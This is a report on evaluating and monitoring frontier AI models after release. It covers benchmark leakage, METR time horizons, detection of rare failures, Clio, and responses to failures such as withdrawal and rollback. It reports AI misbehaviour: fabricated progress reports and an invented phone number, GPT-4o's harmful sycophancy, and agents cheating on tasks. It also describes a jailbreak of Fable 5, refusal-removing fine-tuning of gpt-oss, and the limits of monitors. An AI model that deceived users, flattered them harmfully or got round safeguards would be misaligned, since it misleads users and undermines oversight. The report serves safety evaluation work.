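A test question loses much of its value once the answer is in a model's training data. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note that questions from well-known benchmarks often leak into training data, either directly or as close paraphrases. Researchers are partly responsible for these leaks. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) cite an audit of 255 ChatGPT studies that found researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark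 questions to the models within a year.

A test question that leaks after a model's training distorts a re-test mainly when the new scaffold includes web search and the old one did not. The model can then score higher just by looking up the answers. An evaluator can block pages known to contain answers and check the records of successful runs for lookups.

Keeping the questions hidden is the safest protection, but it is difficult because evaluators send the questions to a company each time they test a model on its servers. For open-weight models, METR has to find a hosting firm that runs the model correctly and agrees not to store the data.

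Writing the tasks usually costs more than protecting them. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks, so that it knows how long each takes a person. If three people each spent eight hours on each of 200 tasks, at $100 an hour, their attempts alone would cost $480,000. If the tasks leak, the evaluator has to pay for replacements and check that they are about as hard as the originals.

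Keeping questions secret also makes bad ones harder to find. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had recently reviewed eight benchmarks, verifying one, judging three to be flawed, and lacking the information to judge the other four. A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample of the questions, let independent reviewers inspect the rest under confidentiality, and withhold some from all models until they are needed for a re-test.

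Evaluators then have to use questions whose answers the organisers keep secret. Starace used GAIA questions with public answers and planned a further check on questions with secret answers, but did not carry it out.

### New tests in real settings

Old tests, hidden or not, cover only the skills that someone thought of before release. For skills that show up in long, messy work, Kapoor and colleagues recommend open-world evaluations. An agent attempts a task that would take a person days or weeks, usually in a real setting, and experts study the records of a few attempts in detail. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA.

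In the first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. This meant signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of some login details. It also made up a phone number for the review.

The trial cost about $1,000. Developing the app took only $25 of that, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had finished its review. An agent that checked less often could presumably do the same job for a small fraction of the price, so the cost of a first success is a poor guide to what later users will pay. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers could use agents to submit many apps.

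A trial like this can show that something has become possible, which is the most urgent thing to know about a dangerous skill, but it is much worse at measuring change. With one or two attempts, luck can affect the results more than the difference between two models does, and a single success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. Human help can also make the agent look more independent than it is. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the information available online grows too, so results from repeating the same trial a year later are not comparable.

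An evaluator could avoid this last problem by running the old and new scaffolds in the same week, when both would have access to the same internet. Tests of hacking skills should use a realistic closed copy of the internet, because models committed break-ins during tests in 2026.

### Why measurement is getting harder

METR has measured public models in a similar way since early 2025, and its experience shows what happens when models become too capable for a test to measure. It expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks of many lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

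The method works well only if the model fails a fair number of the longer tasks. Most of the tasks used for the original measurements took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May 2026, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR's task suite has few very long tasks and that METR, where she works, often has to guess how long a person would need for them. METR's David Rein, quoted in Understanding AI, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, so a released model's time horizon could double without anyone being able to tell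 from this estimate.

The blog post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths it considered most relevant, so one or two extra successes would significantly raise a model's time horizon. Many of those tasks are hacking exercises or machine-learning problems. The post argues that a developer could raise its model's score by collecting similar tasks and training on them.

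*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, covers public models' abilities that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the new tests. METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

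Tasks that people must judge, such as writing a research proposal, are closer to real research but harder to use in a re-test. A computer can check whether code works and will apply the same standard every time, but the people who judge a proposal in December may be stricter than they were in June. Evaluators could deal with much of this by keeping the old answers and having the same judges score old and new ones together, without knowing which are which.

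*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons of individual models were less certain, and a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the evaluator uses the same tasks for a model's first test and its re-test, such an error affects both results, so much of it cancels when they are compared.

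In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to examine whether tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer. Extra length adds almost no difficulty between about 2 and 30 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An evaluator who reports that a model's time horizon has doubled since release should also list the tasks the model can complete now but couldn't before.

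METR is also trying other designs. In its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a piece of training software run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two models on one task, but the same design would suit a re-test. Half the participants could use a released model with the tools from its launch, and half could use the same model with the newest tools.

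### Trackers that follow the newest models

Several organisations publish repeated measurements, but they mostly run the same test on different models. METR's log of updates to its time-horizon page has 17 entries from March 2025 to May 2026. Fifteen add results for models, one announces the page and one corrects the statistical mistake. Only GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appears twice, in November 2025 and February 2026.

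The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise tracks the strongest models of each period. It found that models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. This comparison measures progress from one generation of models to the next, but it does not show what early-2024 models could do with 2025 scaffolds.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The scale can stay useful after individual benchmarks become too easy. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1. But the index measures general capability, so a sharp rise in one dangerous skill could leave it almost unchanged. It can also be a poor guide to practical work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested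 six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. Among other things, it measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. The tracker is too new to show whether Gray Swan will test the same models again.

Evaluators understandably neglect older models, because the newest ones are usually the most capable and evaluators lack the capacity to test even all of those. METR does not promise to cover every notable release, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. Re-testing every old model would be wasteful, but a small panel would be feasible, perhaps two widely used older models and the strongest open-weight one, re-tested every six months with the best current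 tools. The open-weight model is the most important to include, since nobody can recall it.

Academic researchers often test older models. Gringras and Salahshoor, who first published their audit in May 2026, searched 112,303 papers and found 18,574 that evaluate language models. They compared the models in those papers with the strongest one available to the public at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on Epoch's index, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap has been growing by about 4 points a year.

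The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report the date may choose models more carefully, so this figure could be too low for the literature as a whole.

Most of these papers are of little use as re-tests. Only 18.4% of those with full text available give the test date. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% report whether it was on. Without such details, nobody can repeat the test under the old conditions or tell whether a low score came from the model or a poor set-up. Readers may not notice the problem, because about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested.

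Gringras and Salahshoor did not re-run the tests, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change with a stronger model. They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting how researchers tested a model. Evaluators could fill in something similar for every release test, recording the exact model version, date, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold. Filling it in would take little time at release, and these details are very hard to reconstruct two years later.

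## What live use reveals that tests do not

Live monitoring can reveal uses of a model that no evaluator expected and failures too rare to show up in a test of practical size. The evidence is harder to interpret than a test score, though, and the company that sells the model usually holds most of it.

### Why rare failures appear only at scale

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10 million conversations. A test with 10,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of producing this behavior, and an evaluator would need about 30 million prompts for a 95% chance. A service with 100 million daily conversations would have about ten cases a day.

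A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request a thousand times and then answer it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models without using jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it answered each one once, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. Software judged the answers, and even occasional mistakes would inflate the 74% figure because each request had so many answers.

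Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate such small probabilities from fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to write it relative to the altered one. For example, if the altered model answers harmfully 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those answers, the original's rate is 0.20/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate a rate this low from 500 samples.

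Other failures are rare because only unusual prompts trigger them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how risky the worst prompt will be in a set much larger than the one they tested. They measure the probability p that each test prompt gets a harmful answer, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest. They assume that −ln p for the riskiest prompts shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

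In a made-up example, the riskiest prompt in 100 succeeds once in a million attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. This means −ln p, where p is the chance of success, has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will reach 4.1 at 100,000 prompts, so the riskiest of those should succeed about 1.7% of the time. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

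Both methods let evaluators learn more about rare failures from a release test, but the evaluators still have to supply realistic prompts. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the evaluators did.

### Ten real cases among 100,000 false alarms

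The ten daily cases in the first example are useful only if someone can find them. Even a detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations raises about 100,000 false alarms a day when there are 100 million conversations a day. The table assumes the detector also catches all ten real cases.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
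| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 50% |

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, 100,000 alarms take more than 8,000 hours, or a full day's work for about 1,000 people. A second, slower detector can reduce the number that people must review. If it passes 1% of the false alarms on to reviewers, about 1,000 remain, which about ten people could review in a day. If it also misses one real case in ten, the other nine still reach the reviewers.

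A company can also look for several alarms from one account. If false alarms occurred at random, a harmless user with 20 conversations would have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of setting off two or more. But someone whose hobby or job resembles something dangerous will set off the detector repeatedly, and a second detector may make the same mistakes for the same reason.

It is even harder to know how many real cases a detector misses. Someone would have to read conversations that it did not flag, and if only one in 10 million is a real case, finding any would take a very long time. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which tests detectors for signs of psychological risk in conversations, concludes that on unfamiliar kinds of conversation, its analyses generally cannot establish what share of cases the detectors catch or how common such risk is among users.

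### What classifiers catch

Most automatic monitoring begins with a classifier, a program that reads requests, answers or both and flags those that look harmful. It can also block them immediately. Staff usually see only some of what it flags.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, compared the classifiers Anthropic used at the time with separate ratings by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two broadly agreed across groups of similar conversations, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, programmers with questions about networks, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their characters could do. They also often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation of it. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as correct, so the comparison could not reveal mistakes both systems made.

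A classifier is designed to detect problems that developers already know about. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for unknown ones. AI judges pick out ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether the model did anything to cause it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour.

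One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. Without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows, and the user lost all their data. A grader who saw only the code might have thought it was fine. The judges also found cases where ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

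This method depends on the user being unhappy. Someone who gets working instructions for a crime has no reason to complain, so the judges would tend to miss successful misuse. They caught one possible romance scam, but only because the messages the user wanted rewritten sounded distressed. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch.

### Turning old conversations into new tests

Records of live use can also improve the next release test. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers had a new model write its own version of the last answer in real ChatGPT conversations and counted how often it misbehaved. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI replays Codex sessions in a similar way.

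Before GPT-5.4 Thinking came out, the researchers recorded forecasts of how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur, to compare with what happened after release. They also made forecasts for earlier models in hindsight. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, the forecast might be 15 or about 7. The worst forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 10.

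Models also seem unable to tell these replayed conversations from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of the conversations in traditional evaluations such as SWE-bench.

The method cannot be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, so it would still miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Past conversations are also a poor guide to what people will do with a new tool or a much more capable model. Still, a forecast that a company writes down before release is valuable because live use can prove it wrong.

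### Clio and its successor

Clio is Anthropic's system for finding patterns in large numbers of conversations without having people read them. It works in several steps:

1. Claude summarises each conversation in a sample, for example by describing what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. Claude gives each group a title and a description.
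4. The system drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and Claude removes any whose description still contains private information.
5. Clio sorts the remaining groups into broader categories, which analysts can explore on a map.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. At that price, examining 100 million conversations would cost about $49,000 a day, so a large company could afford to examine most of its daily traffic. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% into the right category.

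When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it switches off the last two privacy protections, the minimum group size and the final check. A small number of authorised staff can then trace a group of conversations back to individual accounts. Anthropic found a network of accounts mass-producing search-engine keywords this way. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that checked them one at a time would have had nothing to flag. Anthropic also ran Clio after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, because it knew its testers could not have anticipated every risk.

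Clio is poorly suited to finding once-in-10-million failures. A sample of a million conversations would probably not contain one, and a single case would not form a group. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

Live use is much better than tests for measuring problems that are uncommon but not extremely rare. Anthropic used a privacy-preserving tool on about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 to look for ones that could leave a user with distorted beliefs about reality. It found severe potential for this in about 1 in 1,300. The Decoder reports that the same rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations a day on ChatGPT, which implies a total of roughly 100 million conversations a day. These figures are based only on the conversations, and nobody checked what the users went on to believe or do.

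Anthropic has since let outsiders use Clio's successor, Anthropic Insights. METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each chose their own questions and analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. The studies still depended on the company's willingness to take part.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

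Sycophancy in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a problem that tests missed before release and that became obvious within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

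Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. The company launched the model because of the good results, despite the testers' unease.

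The roll-out of the new version of ChatGPT began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, and it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives an example, credited to Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate feeling hungry and dizzy, and ChatGPT supplied them.

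By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had shown that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to its hands-on testers, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

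The A/B test was a small piece of live monitoring, and it gave a misleading result. OpenAI had used user ratings in both training and evaluating the model, so a model that had learned to flatter people was likely to do well. A larger or longer test would not necessarily have helped, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and OpenAI also needed to know whether the answers were good for them. Judges that look for unhappy users would also have had trouble detecting the problem, since flattery often makes people happy.

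### Claude Code in spring 2026

A year later Anthropic had a comparable problem with Claude Code, although this time the product became less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the users' complaints to three separate changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning because long waits could make the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
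- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep its answers short, which made its code worse. It removed the instruction four days later.

Anthropic had tested all three. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Weeks of internal testing showed no drop in scores from the short-answer instruction, and only a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop.

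Users noticed the decline, but Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. Each change affected different people at different times, and neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use of the model initially reproduced the problems. Anthropic credits the users who sent in feedback or posted examples that others could reproduce.

None of the changes affected the API, so an outside evaluator who re-tested the same Claude models through it in early April would have found nothing wrong, even though many Claude Code customers were using a worse product. Re-tests therefore need to cover the products people use as well as the models. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's hidden instructions, and it wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public.

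Complaints are most useful when a company can check them against its records. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the model's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. A later search of ChatGPT's traffic showed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". This led researchers to a training reward that favoured metaphors about such creatures. The same kind of search could trace habits that, unlike this one, are dangerous.

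### Misuse reports, rewards and incident databases

Companies also publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. OpenAI, for example, described covert influence operations and hackers linked to governments in two reports in 2024. The company's investigators can see the accounts and conversations involved, but the public sees only the cases the company chooses to describe. The reports show real attack methods, which evaluators can turn into tests. They are a poor measure of total misuse because they leave out everyone the company failed to catch. A rise in reported cases may mean more misuse or better detection.

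Rewards for reported flaws, like Anthropic's bug bounties, attract people with the skill and patience to break a model's safeguards. A good report includes steps the company can repeat, so it is much easier to act on than a complaint that the model seems worse. But researchers tend to look for what the programme pays for, and a criminal who finds a valuable jailbreak may prefer to keep it secret. If the researcher and the company keep a report private, other developers whose models have the same weakness may not hear of it.

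Incident databases, which anyone can read, collect cases of harm from news reports and other public sources. They can include harm that never appears in a chat log, such as a person losing a job because of an automated decision. But they miss incidents that nobody made public, and they often can't show which model was involved or what the user asked it to do.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) that governments should connect records of how AI models are used with records of the consequences. A company knows how people use its model, while a hospital or an employer is more likely to see the consequences. If investigators could link an incident to the use that led to it, they could work out which safeguard had failed. Their example is medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration combines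 doctors' reports about individual patients with data on whole populations, and can add a warning to a drug or take it off the market.

The proposal lists information that governments could start to request. The table shows four of the items.

| Information | What it could reveal | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use by industry | Heavy reliance on AI in critical services | Commercially sensitive |
| How much applications use tools | How far AI systems can act on their own | May expose trade secrets |
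| Anonymised chat logs, with consent | Sycophancy and failures of safeguards | Privacy, and people who agree to share may not be typical |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | The scale of misuse and how well safeguards work | May give companies a reason to detect less, and may help attackers |

Information about tools would be particularly useful for re-testing, because evaluators could then test models with the scaffolds customers use. The figures on refusals and closed accounts would be easy to misread, because a company that looks hard for misuse will report more of it than a careless competitor. A regulator that treated a high number as a bad sign would punish the more careful company.

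Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start cheaply by monitoring public sources for evidence of harm, and later consider creating an ombudsman for complaints and requiring reports of major incidents. The British and American institutes already test models before release under voluntary agreements with companies. Stein and colleagues would extend these agreements so that companies also share post-release data.

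Some of what Stein and colleagues wanted now exists. The European Union's AI Act requires certain reports after a system is on the market, including reports of serious incidents. Anthropic's work with Stanford, Oxford and METR gave independent researchers a kind of access that Stein and colleagues wanted governments to support. But a company that chooses which researchers to admit and can stop at any time does not provide the dependable flow of data they had in mind.

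### Conversations that nobody can monitor

People tell chatbots about their health, their relationships and their employers' secrets, so more monitoring reduces their privacy. Even summaries of conversations may reveal private details. Clio relies on Claude to leave them out, and *Urania* (2025) points out that such protections are heuristic, with no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) focuses on extracting private information from such summaries.

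*Urania* offers an alternative based on differential privacy, which requires a published summary to be almost equally likely whether or not any one record is in the data. Nobody can then learn much about a single record from the summary. That protects users well, but it also prevents the summary from drawing attention to a single dangerous conversation. A company that wants both privacy and warnings of rare events needs two systems, one to publish trends and another, with strict limits on access, to investigate individual accounts.

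Anthropic excludes some organisations' conversations from Clio, even for safety investigations, because it has agreed not to retain their data. A filter could still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but if investigators learned of a new kind of attack a month later, they would have no record of these conversations to check. The published Clio results also leave out all business customers, including firms that build their own scaffolds, so the public knows least about the uses in which a model is likely to be most capable.

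How much live use reveals about an open-weight model depends on where people run it. Stein and colleagues note that a cloud company that hosts such a model still processes the requests and could share information about them. When people run a copy on their own hardware, no company sees the requests. Someone planning serious harm has good reason to do that, so low rates of misuse on monitored services are weak evidence about misuse of open-weight models. For these models, evaluators have to rely on re-tests and on incidents that become public.

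### Why an ability can go unused

Live monitoring shows what people have done with a model, which may be far less than what it can do. Suppose a company checks 300 million conversations with a perfect detector and finds none in which the model helped with a certain kind of cyberattack. The company can be 95% confident that this happens in fewer than 1 in 100 million conversations, as long as people keep using the model in the same way. It still does not know whether the model would succeed if a skilled attacker gave it a good scaffold and 50 million tokens, because perhaps nobody tried that in any of the conversations.

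Refusals make the records even less informative because they hide what the model could have answered. A long period without incidents could mean that the model lacks the ability, that its safeguards work, that nobody has made a serious attempt, or that someone succeeded without being noticed. Only a capability test with the safeguards off can distinguish the first explanation from the others.

If a user carries out an attack with a model, the model is capable of helping with that attack, whatever the release test concluded. Even a failed attempt can be a good reason to re-test. If monitors notice customers getting further through a long attack with a new scaffold, evaluators can rebuild that scaffold and find out how far the model gets with a larger budget and no refusals, before one of those customers does.

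## What can be done when a released model fails a test

Finding a danger after release is useful only if the developer can reduce it. That is much easier when the model runs on the developer's own servers than when it is open-weight.

### Restricting a model on the company's own servers

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a range of responses, borrowing from how security teams handle computer break-ins. A company can restrict certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid some uses or shut the model down. It can also combine these, for instance by limiting most customers but not the emergency services.

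The table compares five common responses. The times are rough estimates.

| Response | How fast it works | Whom it harms | What discourages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger filters | Minutes to tighten an existing filter, days or weeks to train a new one | People whose harmless requests it blocks | Complaints, and customers leaving for a less strict competitor |
| Narrower access | Minutes to close an account, much longer if the company must first check who its users are | Legitimate users outside the approved group | Lost sales and the work of checking identities |
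| Removed tools or lower usage limits | Hours | Firms whose products need the tool | Broken products and contract disputes |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day, if the old version is ready to run | People who rely on the newer version's improvements | Embarrassment, and doubt about whether the old version is safer |
| Full withdrawal | Hours | Every user, especially those running critical services | Lost revenue, legal claims and damage to the company's reputation |

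Several of these responses came up within weeks of the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) describes the model as essentially a locked-down version of Mythos 5, which had strong hacking skills and was available only to approved users. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. A company can narrow access quickly only if it already knows who its users are. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models worldwide.

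Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws it had been shown were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. If so, the withdrawal prevented little harm. Customers lost both models for 18 days, though they could still use Anthropic's other models.

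Anthropic helped bring Fable 5 back by training a new, stronger classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the order. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A user whose request is blocked by mistake may therefore still get an answer, though a lower-quality one.

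Anthropic suspects that no model can yet resist every jailbreak, so a company may have to keep adding filters, each of which blocks some harmless work. Complaints then lead the company to loosen the filters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic still blocked work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology. A developer that loosens a filter this much should test its safeguards again, as it would after adding a powerful tool.

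Removing tools or lowering usage limits is most useful when the danger comes from software that outsiders have built around the model, known as scaffolds. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on prompts. Scaffolds that stalled at the old limit can now run without interruption, and someone uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers. Restoring the limit is much faster than retraining the model, but it also breaks legitimate products that depend on the higher limit.

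Returning to an earlier version works best when an update caused the problem, as when OpenAI replaced a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. It may not help much when the failure comes from a better scaffold, because the earlier version can use the same scaffold. The developer should test the old version with current tools before treating it as a safe replacement.

### Why companies hesitate

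Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline 16 hours after release, and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days. Few people had come to depend on either by then. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many other products rely on it. A company may therefore be more reluctant to withdraw a model over a danger found by a re-test a year after release than over the same danger found in the first week.

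Competition further discourages companies from withdrawing a model that fails a test. A company that withdraws its model may lose customers to a rival whose model has the same flaw. It may also expect an open-weight model to match its own soon, which would make the withdrawal less useful.

Preparation can shorten the delay. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a written plan that lists the findings that call for a response and names the people who can order one. They point to Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line. They also want contracts to allow emergency restrictions. Otherwise, a company that has guaranteed a certain amount of uptime could face pressure to restore a dangerous model too soon. They recommend that customers in critical services have a backup.

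Even an immediate response can come too late. If a user has obtained a design for a dangerous pathogen and shared it widely, closing the account may prevent another leak, but the design is still in circulation.

### Open-weight models cannot be recalled

O'Brien and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. When OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* warned that determined attackers could fine-tune them for harm, and that the company could not add safeguards or revoke access afterwards.

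Cloud companies could help to some extent by refusing to host a dangerous model, because most large-scale AI services run on their computers. But the larger gpt-oss model fits on a single chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16 GB. An attacker who needs only one copy can easily run it without a cloud company.

Re-testing an open-weight model can still warn the people who have to defend against it. For example, software companies could learn which kinds of flaw to fix first. But since a re-test cannot make existing copies less dangerous, the developer needs to estimate before release how capable other people could make the model.

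### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to do this for the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as possible. This attacker had strong technical skills, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

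The researchers first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag tasks. They gave it hacking tools and web access but blocked websites that contained the solutions.

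They compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold, and three open-weight models from other developers. Fine-tuning substantially raised many of the biology scores, partly because the model no longer refused. The fine-tuned model still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it was one point ahead. It also did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On outside tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

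In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made little difference. The gain on professional-level tasks was within the margin of error. Without hints, the model completed none of the five simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level task to solve 75% of them.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also considered the added risk small, because existing open-weight models came close to the fine-tuned model's biology scores on most tests. This comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, since the researchers had not fine-tuned the other models. Still, the researchers warned that a series of releases could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level even if each added only a little.

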